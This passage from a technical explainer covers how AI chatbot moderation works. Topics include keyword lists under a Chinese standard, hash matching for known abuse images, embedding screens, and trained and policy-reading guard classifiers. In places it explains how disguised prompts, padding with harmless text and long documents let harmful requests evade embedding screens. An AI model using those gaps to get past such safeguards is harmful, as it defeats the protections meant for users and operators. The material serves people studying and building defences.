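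The library doesn't have to cover the other 14 risks, which include defamation, disclosure of trade secrets and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Text involving these risks rarely contains telltale words, which may be why, under the appendix, classification models should cover all 31 risks but keywords need not.

These numbers are less legally binding than they may appear in the table. The appendix is marked "for reference", and a guide by Tech Jacks Solutions lists the whole standard as recommended, not mandatory. In an earlier Chinese document translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the keyword library was part of the main text. Providers still have good reason to follow the appendix, because China requires a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion, and the standard supports their registration.

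The two banks of refusal questions also discourage blocking by keyword alone. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model should refuse at least 95% of those drawn from the bank of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those drawn from the bank it should answer. Many sensitive words probably appear in both banks, because a harmless question about ethnicity or Chinese history can share its vocabulary with a prohibited one. A service that blocked every question containing such a word would therefore struggle to meet both limits.

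Tests from before the standard took effect give an idea of how Chinese services use keywords. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 politically sensitive questions to five chatbots in March 2025. Each question had an English, a simplified Chinese and a traditional Chinese version, and they asked each of the 240 versions five times. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 at least once, and ByteDance's Doubao blocked 14. The researchers chose questions likely to trigger censorship, so these counts don't show how often the services block everyday questions.

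When any of the other four services (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) rejected a question before starting to answer, it did so in all five runs. Either a word list or a classifier that always gives the same text the same score would produce this result. The better evidence for a word list is that every rejected question contained a combination of terms that triggered the filter on its own. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao rejected the same questions in both forms of Chinese but a largely different set in English, as one would expect if each language had its own list.

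Answers were blocked much less consistently. Of the 349 questions with blocked answers, only 29 had them blocked in all five runs. A model words its answer differently each time, so a sensitive term may appear in one version and not in another.

These checks can also remove a correct answer to a simple question. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the model named Xi Jinping and briefly described his position. The service sent this answer to the user's browser but then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek blocked its answer to the same question, which the researchers attribute to Xi's name appearing.

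Users may not learn why a block occurred, even if the operator can see the matching term. DeepSeek's interface showed no warning when it rejected a request, so the researchers had to inspect the network traffic to tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* reports that with earlier chatbots, a sensitive word in the request or the answer forced the user to restart the conversation.

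### Matching known illegal images

Context matters much less for images of child sexual abuse. They are illegal whatever text a user sends with them, so the screen only has to recognise a known image. Hash matching does this by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, with a list of hashes of known illegal images. The company can run the check without keeping the images themselves.

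An ordinary cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different result. Companies therefore use perceptual hashes, which depend on what the image looks like. A simple version works as follows:

1. The software shrinks the image to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. It records a 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a fingerprint of 64 digits.
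3. It compares this fingerprint with those on the list and reports a match if only a few digits differ.

Resizing or compressing a photograph barely changes which parts are bright and which are dark, so the copy's fingerprint stays close to the original's. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are more sophisticated tools for the same purpose. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends both but notes that developers also need access to a list of known hashes, which not every service provides.

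Allowing more digits to differ between hashes catches more altered copies but makes accidental matches with unrelated images more likely. A false match can have serious consequences because it may lead to a report to the authorities. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* describes how the company computes a perceptual hash of each image that users send to its own services and compares it with a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that receives reports of child abuse material. If there is a match, Anthropic sends NCMEC information about the input and the account, notifies the user and provides an email address for reporting errors. OpenAI checks uploads against hashes from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a child protection organisation.

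Between January and June 2026, Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports to NCMEC, and 12,614 of them (about 84%) came from hash matches. That percentage doesn't measure the share of all illegal images that hash matching found, because an image that nobody has catalogued can't produce a match. Companies use trained classifiers to look for previously unseen images.

A general moderation tool does not replace either method. OpenAI's free tool accepts images, but its category for sexual content involving children covers only text. OpenAI warns developers not to use the tool as a substitute for dedicated detection.

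### Other uses in modern systems

Most companies now combine rules with models that learn from examples. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) describes this as the general design of moderation tools from Microsoft's Azure, OpenAI and Alibaba, with rules handling the straightforward violations. Anthropic uses Claude models as classifiers for specific kinds of policy violation and uses hash comparison only for known abuse images.

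Regular expressions work well for detecting card numbers, email addresses and many identity numbers because these have a fixed format. The software can hide the match instead of blocking the request. If a customer pastes in a receipt to ask about a refund, the software can replace all but the last four digits of the card number before the model reads the text. But patterns miss personal information without a standard form, such as "the nurse who lives above the bakery", which may identify someone in a small village as surely as a phone number would.

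Rules also prepare text for other checks. Computers can store the "é" in "café" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two versions look identical on screen, but a simple search treats them as different words. Normalising converts such variants to one form. Reflex-Guard, a screen that compares texts by meaning, also includes this step. Too much normalising creates new errors. If the software removes every accent and tilde, the Spanish "año" ("year") becomes "ano" ("anus"), and a New Year's greeting could trigger a filter for sexual content.

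Word lists need little memory or computing power, so they are also useful on phones and other devices that may be offline. For models that run on a user's device, the Standardization Administration of China requires providers to check generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and to update the libraries regularly when the device is connected.

Finally, a rule can serve as an emergency block. If a company discovers that its model has started recommending a web address that now leads to a fake bank login page, an engineer can block that address within minutes, while retraining a classifier would take much longer. The block might also stop the model from warning a user who asks whether the address is safe, so the engineer should remove it once a better fix is ready. The rule will also miss an identical page if the scammers open one at another address.

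## Screening by text embeddings

A screen can compare requests by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what texts mean. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a new request can match a known harmful one even when the wording is different. For example, a word list would miss the request to trick an old woman by posing as her grandson, but an embedding screen could match it to "Draft a message from a grandchild who urgently needs cash, for me to send to pensioners", which involves the same fraud but shares few telling words with it.

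Embedding screens are fast, run on modest hardware and can start from a few dozen examples. They detect the subject of a request well but the user's intent much less well, so a company shouldn't rely on them alone.

### From a request to a vector

A sentence encoder is a language model, often a small one, that turns a text into an embedding. It usually works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one.
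2. Its layers adjust each token's vector to reflect the other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers in "bank account" and "river bank".
3. It pools the token vectors into a single vector, usually by averaging them.
4. It scales this vector to length one by dividing every number in it by the vector's length.

If h₁ to hₙ are the vectors of the n tokens, the pooled vector is e = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. Its length ‖e‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the embedding is e/‖e‖.

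Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a request has three tokens with the vectors (6, 2), (4, 1) and (2, 6). Their average is (4, 3), which has a length of √(16 + 9) = 5. Dividing the average by its length gives the embedding, (0.8, 0.6).

After scaling to length one, two embeddings can differ only in direction. The usual measure of their closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. The software calculates it by multiplying the vectors' matching numbers and adding up the results. A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

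Encoders typically learn from pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or two paraphrases. Training moves the vectors of each pair closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. The pairs are not labeled for harm. A question about poisoning a dog and one about treating a poisoned dog concern the same subject, so an encoder is likely to place them close together.

The scale of the similarities also varies between encoders. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung et al., 2024) compared randomly chosen prompts using 11 encoders. The average similarity was 0.09 with one encoder and 0.72 with another. If the second encoder's similarities follow a bell curve, about a quarter of random pairs would score above 0.75. A cutoff of 0.75 that would be fairly strict with the first encoder would therefore be useless with the second, so a developer who changes the encoder needs to set the cutoff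 again.

### Three decision rules

The simplest rule is to look for the nearest neighbour. The company stores the embeddings of known harmful requests, and the screen flags a new request if its embedding's similarity to any of them reaches a cutoff.

A second rule compares the request's vector with the average vector of the examples in a category, such as fraud. This takes one comparison per category, however many examples the company has, but averaging discards the differences between examples.

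The third rule is a classifier trained on embeddings that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Logistic regression, a common choice, gives each number in the embedding a weight and calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the embedding, w is the list of weights, and w·x means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The number b shifts every total up or down, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The formula turns any total into a value of p between 0 and 1. The screen flags the request if p reaches the threshold.

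Suppose a bank's chatbot receives two requests. Request A is "Write a text that gets people to send me their banking password", and its embedding is (0.8, 0.6). Request B is "How can I spot a text that's after my banking password?", and its embedding is (0.28, 0.96). The bank has already stored A as a harmful request. It also has a classifier with weights w = (4, −2) and bias b = −1.

| | Request A (harmful) | Question B (preventive) |
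|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the stored request | 1.00 | 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbour, cutoff 0.75 | Flag | Flag |
| w·x + b | 3.2 − 1.2 − 1 = 1.0 | 1.12 − 1.92 − 1 = −1.8 |
| p | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Trained classifier, threshold 0.25 | Flag | No flag |

The nearest-neighbour rule flags the request from the customer who wants to avoid the fraud, because both texts are about stealing banking passwords and the rule has no information about which differences between texts matter. The classifier separates the two texts because it has learned from labelled examples that a high first number suggests a harmful request and a high second number suggests a harmless one.

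Storing harmless examples as well can improve the nearest-neighbour rule. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a version in which the 13 closest examples vote on each text. Each vote has a weight of 1/d, where d is 1 minus the example's similarity to the text. Suppose the bank also stores a harmless security question with the embedding (0, 1), and only the two stored texts vote on B. The harmful text has a d of 0.20 and a weight of 5, while the harmless one has a d of 0.04 and a weight of 25. The harmful share of the vote is 5/30, or 0.17, so a threshold of 0.25 would let B through.

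Harmless examples are harder to use with the average-vector rule because safe texts can vary widely. A company could average some safe texts and flag anything far from that average, without having to collect harmful examples. But if two safe texts have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), their average points in the direction (1, 0), and each has a similarity of only 0.6 to it. A harmful text at (0.96, 0.28) has a similarity of 0.96, so the rule would rate it as safer than either safe text.

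This also happens with real data. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) used two datasets in which people had labelled safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. It measured AUC, which here is the chance that a rule ranks a random safe answer as safer than a random unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four encoders, similarity to the average safe answer had an AUC of 0.46 to 0.55. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one and scoring answers along the resulting direction raised the AUC to 0.59 to 0.74. Logistic regression on the same embeddings reached 0.63 to 0.84. The embeddings therefore contained information about safety, but extracting it required unsafe examples.

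The average-vector rule is better suited to keeping a chatbot on its subject. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi averaged the embeddings of 86 questions about Japanese export controls and refused requests that were too far from the average. This rule held up better than a trained classifier when export-control terms were added to off-topic questions. The filter only had to detect whether a question was on topic, though, and most of the questions it refused could have been harmless.

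### Closeness measures subject more than intent

Kadadekar's test was hard because both answers to a question are usually about the same subject. Even the better rule, which used both averages, was far from good enough to deploy. When Kadadekar set its threshold to let through about 5% of unsafe answers on one of the two collections, the rule accepted only 15% to 26% of the safe ones.

Requests present a similar problem. Kim and colleagues measured the similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look like them, using XSTest and some pairs they wrote themselves. They rescaled the results so that 0 is the similarity of two random prompts and 1 is a perfect match. Averaged over the 11 encoders, four of the ten kinds of pair scored as follows:

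| How the harmless prompt differs | Rescaled similarity |
|---|---|
| It asks about a historical event without endorsing it | 0.64 |
| It concerns a setting such as a video game | 0.59 |
| It uses an alarming word in another sense | 0.42 |
| It uses an alarming word figuratively | 0.36 |

The last two rows show that an encoder, unlike a word list, can use the rest of the sentence to tell killing a frozen program from killing a person. It is much less sensitive to the difference between stealing a car and stealing one in *Grand Theft Auto*, or between asking why Hitler attacked Poland and asking why he was right to do so. In these pairs, a few words change whether the request is acceptable but barely change its subject.

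Negation probably causes the same problem. "Which medicines can I safely take together?" and "Which medicines can I not safely take together?" differ by one word, and someone planning to harm themselves could use the answer to either. A worried parent is more likely to ask the second. Kim and colleagues didn't test negation separately, so their results don't show how often encoders fail to capture it or how much this would affect screening.

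Another of Ronchetti's experiments supports the same conclusion. It used embeddings to judge whether a passage supported an answer, which depends on how the statements relate and very little on their subject. The AUC stayed between 0.46 and 0.56, close to chance, even on texts short enough for the encoder to process in full.

### Reflex-Guard

Embeddings can still produce high scores on a test where harmful and harmless requests differ in subject and style. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha et al., 2026) describes a screen that can run on a company's own hardware. After some text clean-up, an encoder with 33 million parameters turns each request into 384 numbers, and a classifier uses them to compute a harm score. The researchers compared seven classifiers.

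Their dataset had 30,568 prompts. For training, they used 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's collection of attempts to draw harmful answers from a model, and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The test set had 2,568 harmful prompts from three other collections and another 2,000 from AlpacaEval. At a threshold of 0.25, the seven classifiers did as follows:

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | Average time | Slowest 1% took at least |
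|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 95.9% | 95.2% | 70 ms | 464 ms |
| LightGBM | 95.8% | 95.1% | 55 ms | 285 ms |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 93.0% | 194 ms | 423 ms |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 53 ms | 326 ms |
| XGBoost | 94.3% | 94.0% | 86 ms | 541 ms |
| AdaBoost | 92.5% | 92.8% | 117 ms | 355 ms |
| Nearest neighbours (5) | 86.0% | 96.3% | 89 ms | 492 ms |

All the classifiers except logistic regression and nearest neighbours combine many small decision trees. The extra complexity helped little. Logistic regression, which uses the formula from the worked example with 384 weights instead of two, came within about a percentage point of the best recall.

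Ahmed and colleagues report as their main result 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, an older version of Meta's guard model. The recall comes from HistGradientBoosting and the time from LightGBM, which had nearly the same recall (95.8%). The 37.6 milliseconds includes only the encoder (35.3) and the classifier (2.3). With the rest of the software included, LightGBM took 55 milliseconds on average. The Llama Guard 2 time comes from earlier work, and the researchers didn't run that model on their own hardware. A system with 33 million parameters should be much faster than one with billions, but these figures don't give a reliable ratio.

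The researchers ranked the systems by recall divided by the logarithm of the delay. Logistic regression came first with 16.8, and Llama Guard 2 scored 11.9. The formula ignores false positives, so a program that flagged every request within a millisecond would score 100.

Ahmed and colleagues report a false positive rate of 5.4% for logistic regression. If one request in every thousand were harmful, as in the earlier example of a million requests, fewer than 2% of the requests it flagged would be harmful.

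The choice of prompts probably made the test easier too. All the harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, so a classifier could do well by learning how AlpacaEval's instructions differ from prompts that people write to provoke a model. Almost a third of the harmful test prompts were in Bengali, while AlpacaEval is in English, so the test can't show whether the screen would also flag a harmless question in Bengali.

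### The threshold of 0.03

Ahmed and colleagues also tested the HistGradientBoosting version on three families of disguised prompts. At the usual threshold of 0.25, it flagged every prompt from two of the families but none of the 60 from the third, which surround the harmful request with harmless-looking text. Those 60 prompts scored 0.05 on average, and the screen flagged all of them at a threshold of 0.03.

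Pooling is a likely reason for the low scores. It produces one embedding for the whole text, so harmless material moves that embedding closer to those of harmless requests. The classifier then gives the text a low score, though still higher than that of most ordinary requests.

The researchers report that lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caused no false positives, because none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. This conflicts with their main results. If no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, the same classifier would have had no false positives at 0.25 either, and its precision would have been 100%, not 95.2%. A precision of 95.2% implies that it flagged about 5% or 6% of harmless prompts at 0.25, and it would flag at least as many at 0.03.

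Real traffic would also contain more borderline requests than AlpacaEval does. A novelist's question about a poisoning or a nurse's question about an overdose could easily score above 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold only when a request is structured like the disguise. Most users would be unaffected, but people who write that way for honest reasons would be falsely flagged more often. With only 60 examples of the disguise, it is also unclear whether a threshold of 0.03 would catch other versions.

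### Vector search in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit uses nearest neighbours mainly to identify what a user is asking for. If a bank wants its chatbot to stay out of politics, the developer writes a few example messages, such as "Who should I vote for?", labels them "ask about politics" and adds a rule that the chatbot should decline. The toolkit stores the examples' embeddings.

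When a customer asks which party has the best tax plan, the toolkit finds the stored examples closest to the question and includes them in a prompt to a language model. The model then identifies the customer's intent, and the toolkit applies the rule for that intent. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on banking questions with 77 intents and found that it needed at least three stored examples of each intent to work well.

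In this design, the embeddings only select examples, and the language model makes the decision. The toolkit's original checks for harmful requests and answers prompt a language model directly. With both checks on, GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts and 2% of helpful ones. Because these checks don't use vector search, Rebedea and colleagues' safety results don't show how well embedding screens work.

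NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* also describes an optional mode in which the toolkit gives a request the label of the closest example if the similarity score is high enough. The suggested threshold is 0.75, and the toolkit normally calls the language model instead when the score is lower. NVIDIA recommends this mode only for developers with enough examples, and advises them to raise the threshold to 0.8 if they see false positives. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.embeddings.basic*, the software ranks the examples by cosine similarity but converts the result to an older scale before applying the threshold.

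By default, the toolkit uses a small encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and compares the request with every stored example, according to NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers*. With 10,000 examples of 384 numbers each, this takes about four million multiplications, which is trivial for a modern processor. Companies with much larger collections can use approximate search, which is faster but occasionally misses the closest match.

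Other products use nearest neighbours to block requests directly. *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the documentation for AISIX, describes a list of "deny" examples and an optional list of "allow" examples. The software blocks any text that is too close to a deny example and, if there is an allow list, any text that isn't close enough to an example on it. A match with a deny example always takes priority, so question B from the worked example would stay blocked even if the developer added it to the allow list.

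### Arabic prompts and unfamiliar data

A classifier can lose much of its accuracy when requests differ from its training data. AlDahoul and Zaki encountered this in ArGuard, a 2026 competition to detect harmful Arabic content. The organisers supplied 16,831 labelled prompts for training, about 80% of them unsafe. The prompts included regional dialects and disguised requests.

AlDahoul and Zaki combined an OpenAI encoder with logistic regression. Their classifier had an accuracy of 96% and a macro F1 of 0.93 on the 2,405 prompts that the organisers provided for development. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting unsafe prompts and one for detecting safe prompts. The classifier did much worse on the final test, which had 4,810 prompts, half of them safe.

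The different mix of safe and unsafe prompts can't fully explain this. In development, the classifier correctly identified 88% of safe prompts and 97% of unsafe ones. At those rates, its accuracy on an evenly split test would have been about 92.5%. The researchers don't give its score on the final test, but they replaced it with a method that was 85% accurate, so it presumably scored lower than that. The prompts themselves, or the way people labelled them, had probably changed too.

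The replacement was a nearest-neighbour rule that used only the unsafe training examples. It flagged a new prompt if the average distance to the five closest unsafe examples was below 0.45, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Its macro F1 was 0.845, well below the first classifier's development score, but the researchers still preferred it.

A simple distance rule may have done better because it didn't depend on the few safe examples in the training data. This is only one team's result, though, and nearest neighbours had the lowest recall of the seven methods in Reflex-Guard's test. Another task in the competition shows the effect of new data more clearly, because AlDahoul and Zaki used the same method throughout. They sorted prompts into seven categories with the OpenAI encoder and logistic regression, and macro F1 fell from 0.85 in development to 0.72 in the final test.

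Retraining the encoder doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a whole encoder to detect unsafe prompts, not just a classifier on top of fixed embeddings. Their largest model had an F1 of 88 out of 100 on new prompts from the collection used for training, but only 62 on ToxicChat. Some of that gap is probably because ToxicChat uses a different definition of harm and has a smaller share of harmful prompts. A company moving a screen to a new product would face both problems and would need labelled requests from that product to measure them.

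### Long texts

Pooling makes harmful requests especially hard to detect in long documents. Suppose a user uploads 1,000 tokens, of which 100 form a harmful request with an average token vector of (4, 3). The other 900 are harmless and average (0, 5). If each token's vector stays the same in the longer text, the pooled vector is (0.4, 4.8), which scales to about (0.08, 1.00). The classifier from the worked example scores the harmful request 0.73 on its own but the whole document only 0.07. The document's similarity to the stored request A is only 0.66, so the nearest-neighbour rule misses it too.

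Many encoders also have a length limit. The default encoder in NeMo Guardrails normally processes only the first 256 tokens, or perhaps 200 English words, so it would miss a harmful request at the end of a long letter.

Ronchetti tested this encoder on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, using 50 stored examples each of allowed and harmful texts. The AUC was 0.79 with short stored examples and 0.89 with longer ones, even though the encoder still read only the beginning of each text. A different encoder that read the prompts in full scored 0.85, and dividing the text into overlapping windows of about 256 tokens hardly changed that score.

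Reading only the beginning worked well because the harmful subject usually ran through the whole prompt. The first, middle and last parts gave almost equally good results. The test therefore provides little evidence about long, harmless documents with one harmful paragraph, where windows should help most. Windows also take more computing time, and each one makes the screen more likely to flag a harmless prompt. To limit these errors, Ronchetti averaged the two highest window scores instead of using only the highest.

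Harmless messages in a long conversation can dilute a short harmful one in the same way, so AISIX screens each of the user's messages separately. As a result, the screen can't use earlier messages to interpret an ambiguous reply such as "Yes, do that for all of them".

### Discovering misuse without examples

All three decision rules look for harms that a company already knows about. Embeddings can also help find new ones, because software can group similar conversations before anyone has labelled them. Anthropic's Clio, which the company introduced in December 2024, does this after the conversations have taken place:

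1. A Claude model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. An encoder turns the summaries into embeddings.
3. A clustering algorithm called k-means puts similar summaries together. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the closest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries and repeats the process until the groups settle.
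4. Claude gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups under broader headings.

Analysts can then look for groups that are unexpected, growing quickly or full of flagged conversations. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that are too small. In one case, it revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although each conversation looked acceptable on its own.

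The weakness of embeddings matters less in Clio because it doesn't block users for being in a group. If Clio puts fraudsters and fraud investigators together, an analyst can examine the group and separate them. The groups can also reveal errors in other screens. For example, Anthropic found that its classifiers had flagged some harmless discussions of combat in role-playing games.

Clustering is less useful for rare harms. One person's request about a pathogen may never fall in a cluster large enough for analysts to see, and the summary may omit the detail that made the request dangerous. Clustering also reveals a new kind of misuse too late to stop the first answers, but once analysts recognise it, they can use examples of it as training data or add them to a nearest-neighbour screen.

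### Using embeddings as a first check

One of the main advantages of screening by embeddings is that new examples are easy to add. If scammers start asking for fake delivery notices, an analyst can store five such requests, and a nearest-neighbour screen will immediately compare new requests with them. Reviewers can see which stored example caused a flag, and can remove a bad example as easily as an entry in a word list. A classifier trained on embeddings must be retrained to use new examples, but fitting its few hundred weights is much faster than retraining a language model.

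Each new example can also cause new false positives. Requests for fake delivery notices are close to questions from people who have received one, so the analyst should store some of those questions as harmless examples and check how the screen treats them. Replacing the encoder is more work, because the company must convert every stored example again and choose new thresholds.

Running the screen locally helps protect privacy. A hospital, for example, can check requests without sending patients' questions to an outside moderation service. This benefit is lost if the encoder runs on an outside server, as OpenAI's does.

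Better encoders should reduce the confusion between subject and intent. In one family that Kim and colleagues tested, larger encoders separated harmful prompts from close harmless rewrites more clearly, but the largest had 4.9 billion parameters and would lose much of the speed advantage. Contrastive training, which teaches an encoder to place some pairs of texts close together and others far apart, might also help. Kim and colleagues compared two versions of an encoder trained this way, and the one that had learned from sentences that imply or contradict each other was slightly worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless rewrites. Those sentence pairs weren't about harm, so the result doesn't rule out contrastive training for safety. Training on pairs like A and B would address the problem more directly, if they cover enough of the ways harmful and harmless requests can resemble each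 other.

The most practical response is to use embeddings only as a first check and send anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate classifier. Ahmed and colleagues recommend a second check for scores near the threshold. At Reflex-Guard's reported error rates, a company that sent on every flagged request would run the second classifier on about 55,000 of the million requests in the earlier example. If the first check takes 53 milliseconds and the second 255, the average delay would be about 67 milliseconds. Most users whose requests were wrongly flagged by the first check would then have only a short wait.

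The second check can't catch harmful requests that the first one lets through, which in this example would be 53 out of 1,000. Lowering the first check's threshold would reduce that number but require more second checks, a reasonable tradeoff for fraud or harassment. For biological weapons, where one miss could be catastrophic, a company has good reason to run a stronger classifier on every request.

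## Classifiers trained on examples and classifiers that read a policy

The stronger classifiers that companies run after an embedding screen, or instead of one, differ in where they get their rules. A conventional trained classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI points out that such a classifier is not given the policy behind those labels and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. A policy-reading classifier receives the text of the policy with each request.

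A hardware shop might want its chatbot to explain how locks work but not how to break into a building. To train a classifier for this, the shop would collect questions about locks, pay people to label them and adjust the model until its scores matched the labels. If the shop later decided to help customers who had locked themselves out, it would have to change many labels and train the model again. If it used a classifier that reads a written policy instead, it could make the same change by editing a sentence in the policy.

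Trained classifiers are usually faster and cheaper, and with enough good labels they can also be more accurate, but classifiers that read a policy are much easier to change. Several current products combine the two.

### OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is still the most detailed public account of training a moderation classifier. It describes an early version of OpenAI's free moderation tool, which scored texts for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for the worst forms of the first three.

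The main difficulty was finding harmful examples. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that the researchers sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Someone reading prompts at random would get through about 2,500 before finding one about self-harm, and nearly 6,000 before finding a hateful threat. The researchers therefore used the classifier itself to choose what people should label next, a method called active learning:

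1. They drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest version of the classifier.
2. They chose some texts at random, some with high scores in a category and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. People labelled the chosen texts, and the researchers added them to the training data, retrained the classifier and started again.

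In one experiment, researchers used a classifier to score 500,000 texts each round and selected about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the selected texts were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen texts. The share of hateful threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 13, while a random batch would probably contain one or none. The researchers still needed some random picks to keep the training data closer to real traffic and because these could turn up harmful texts that the classifier wrongly scored near zero.

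The rarity of harmful text also made it hard to check the labellers' work. A labeller who marked every prompt as safe would be right about self-harm more than 99.9% of the time. For each category, auditors therefore checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%, then calculated the labellers' F1. To find other mistakes, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other. They audited a sample of the texts where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, people labelled all the disputed texts again.

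The researchers had almost no examples for some categories, so they had GPT-3 write some, using a template that specified details such as the narrator, the kind of text and the standard of spelling. They also used synthetic text to correct a bias. An early version of the classifier scored the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers generated sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a black blanket, and labelled only the sentences about people as hateful. The classifier then had to learn that neither the insult nor the name of the group was enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

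The next table shows how three sets of training data affected performance on OpenAI's real traffic. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training data | Hate | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
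| All of these, plus 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Synthetic examples helped, but real traffic helped far more, especially with self-harm. Public datasets consisted largely of short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while the prompts people sent to OpenAI's models were usually much longer. Performance fell when the researchers added a large amount of synthetic text without having people check the labels.

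The classifier was a small GPT model with its last layer replaced by eight small networks, one for each category. It read a text once and produced eight scores, so a developer could set a different threshold for each.

Some of the classifier's mistakes arose because it inferred the rules from examples. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, so the classifier probably learned to treat the phrase itself as hateful. To look for similar errors, Markov and colleagues removed words from training texts until the harm score fell below 0.8. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of the words identified this way did suggest harm. The others included punctuation marks and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised. The researchers could correct such errors only by adding counterexamples to the training data.

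### Guard models

A guard model writes its verdict as text instead of producing a fixed set of scores. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, introduced the format that most later ones follow. They started from a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters and fine-tuned it on inputs with four parts:

1. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's answers
2. a numbered list of harm categories, describing what is and isn't acceptable in each
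3. the conversation
4. the required format of the verdict

The guard model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a line with the numbers of the categories that apply. A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as a harm score. Developers can set a threshold on that score, as they would with any other classifier.

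In one research example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The same guard model can judge both the safe request and the unsafe answer, because only the wording of its instruction changes between the two tasks.

Llama Guard receives a list of rules, which makes it partly a policy-reading classifier. A model given such a list could still classify text by what it had learned about harm in general, so Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to use the list. In some training examples they deleted the category that a harmful text violated and changed the label to "safe". A plan for a burglary was therefore labelled unsafe when criminal planning was on the list and safe when it wasn't. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them.

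Llama Guard could apply a policy it hadn't been trained on, to some extent. On a test set that OpenAI released with its 2022 paper, its AUPRC was 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the researchers also included two to four examples for each category. OpenAI's own tool scored 0.856. The two companies' categories overlap, which left little room for improvement, but adding examples still helped more than switching to OpenAI's categories did.

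Further training also helped the model adapt. After fine-tuning on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it, evidently because what it had learned about one policy carried over to another.

Llama Guard's dataset was small, with 13,997 labelled pairs of requests and answers, a quarter of them set aside for testing. Only 89 of the requests were in the self-harm category. The training data for Qwen3Guard, the Alibaba guard model with the "controversial" label, had more than 1.19 million samples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, other language models wrote part of this data. The team paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", for much the same reason that OpenAI's researchers wrote insults about blankets. Models with safety training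 rarely write harmful answers, so the team used base models, which haven't had that training, to write them.

Qwen3Guard also reports whether an answer is a refusal, which is useful when a harmless answer follows a harmful request. One version has an extra layer that labels each token as the main model writes it. This version doesn't have to wait for the complete answer, but it is slightly less accurate than the version that writes verdicts.

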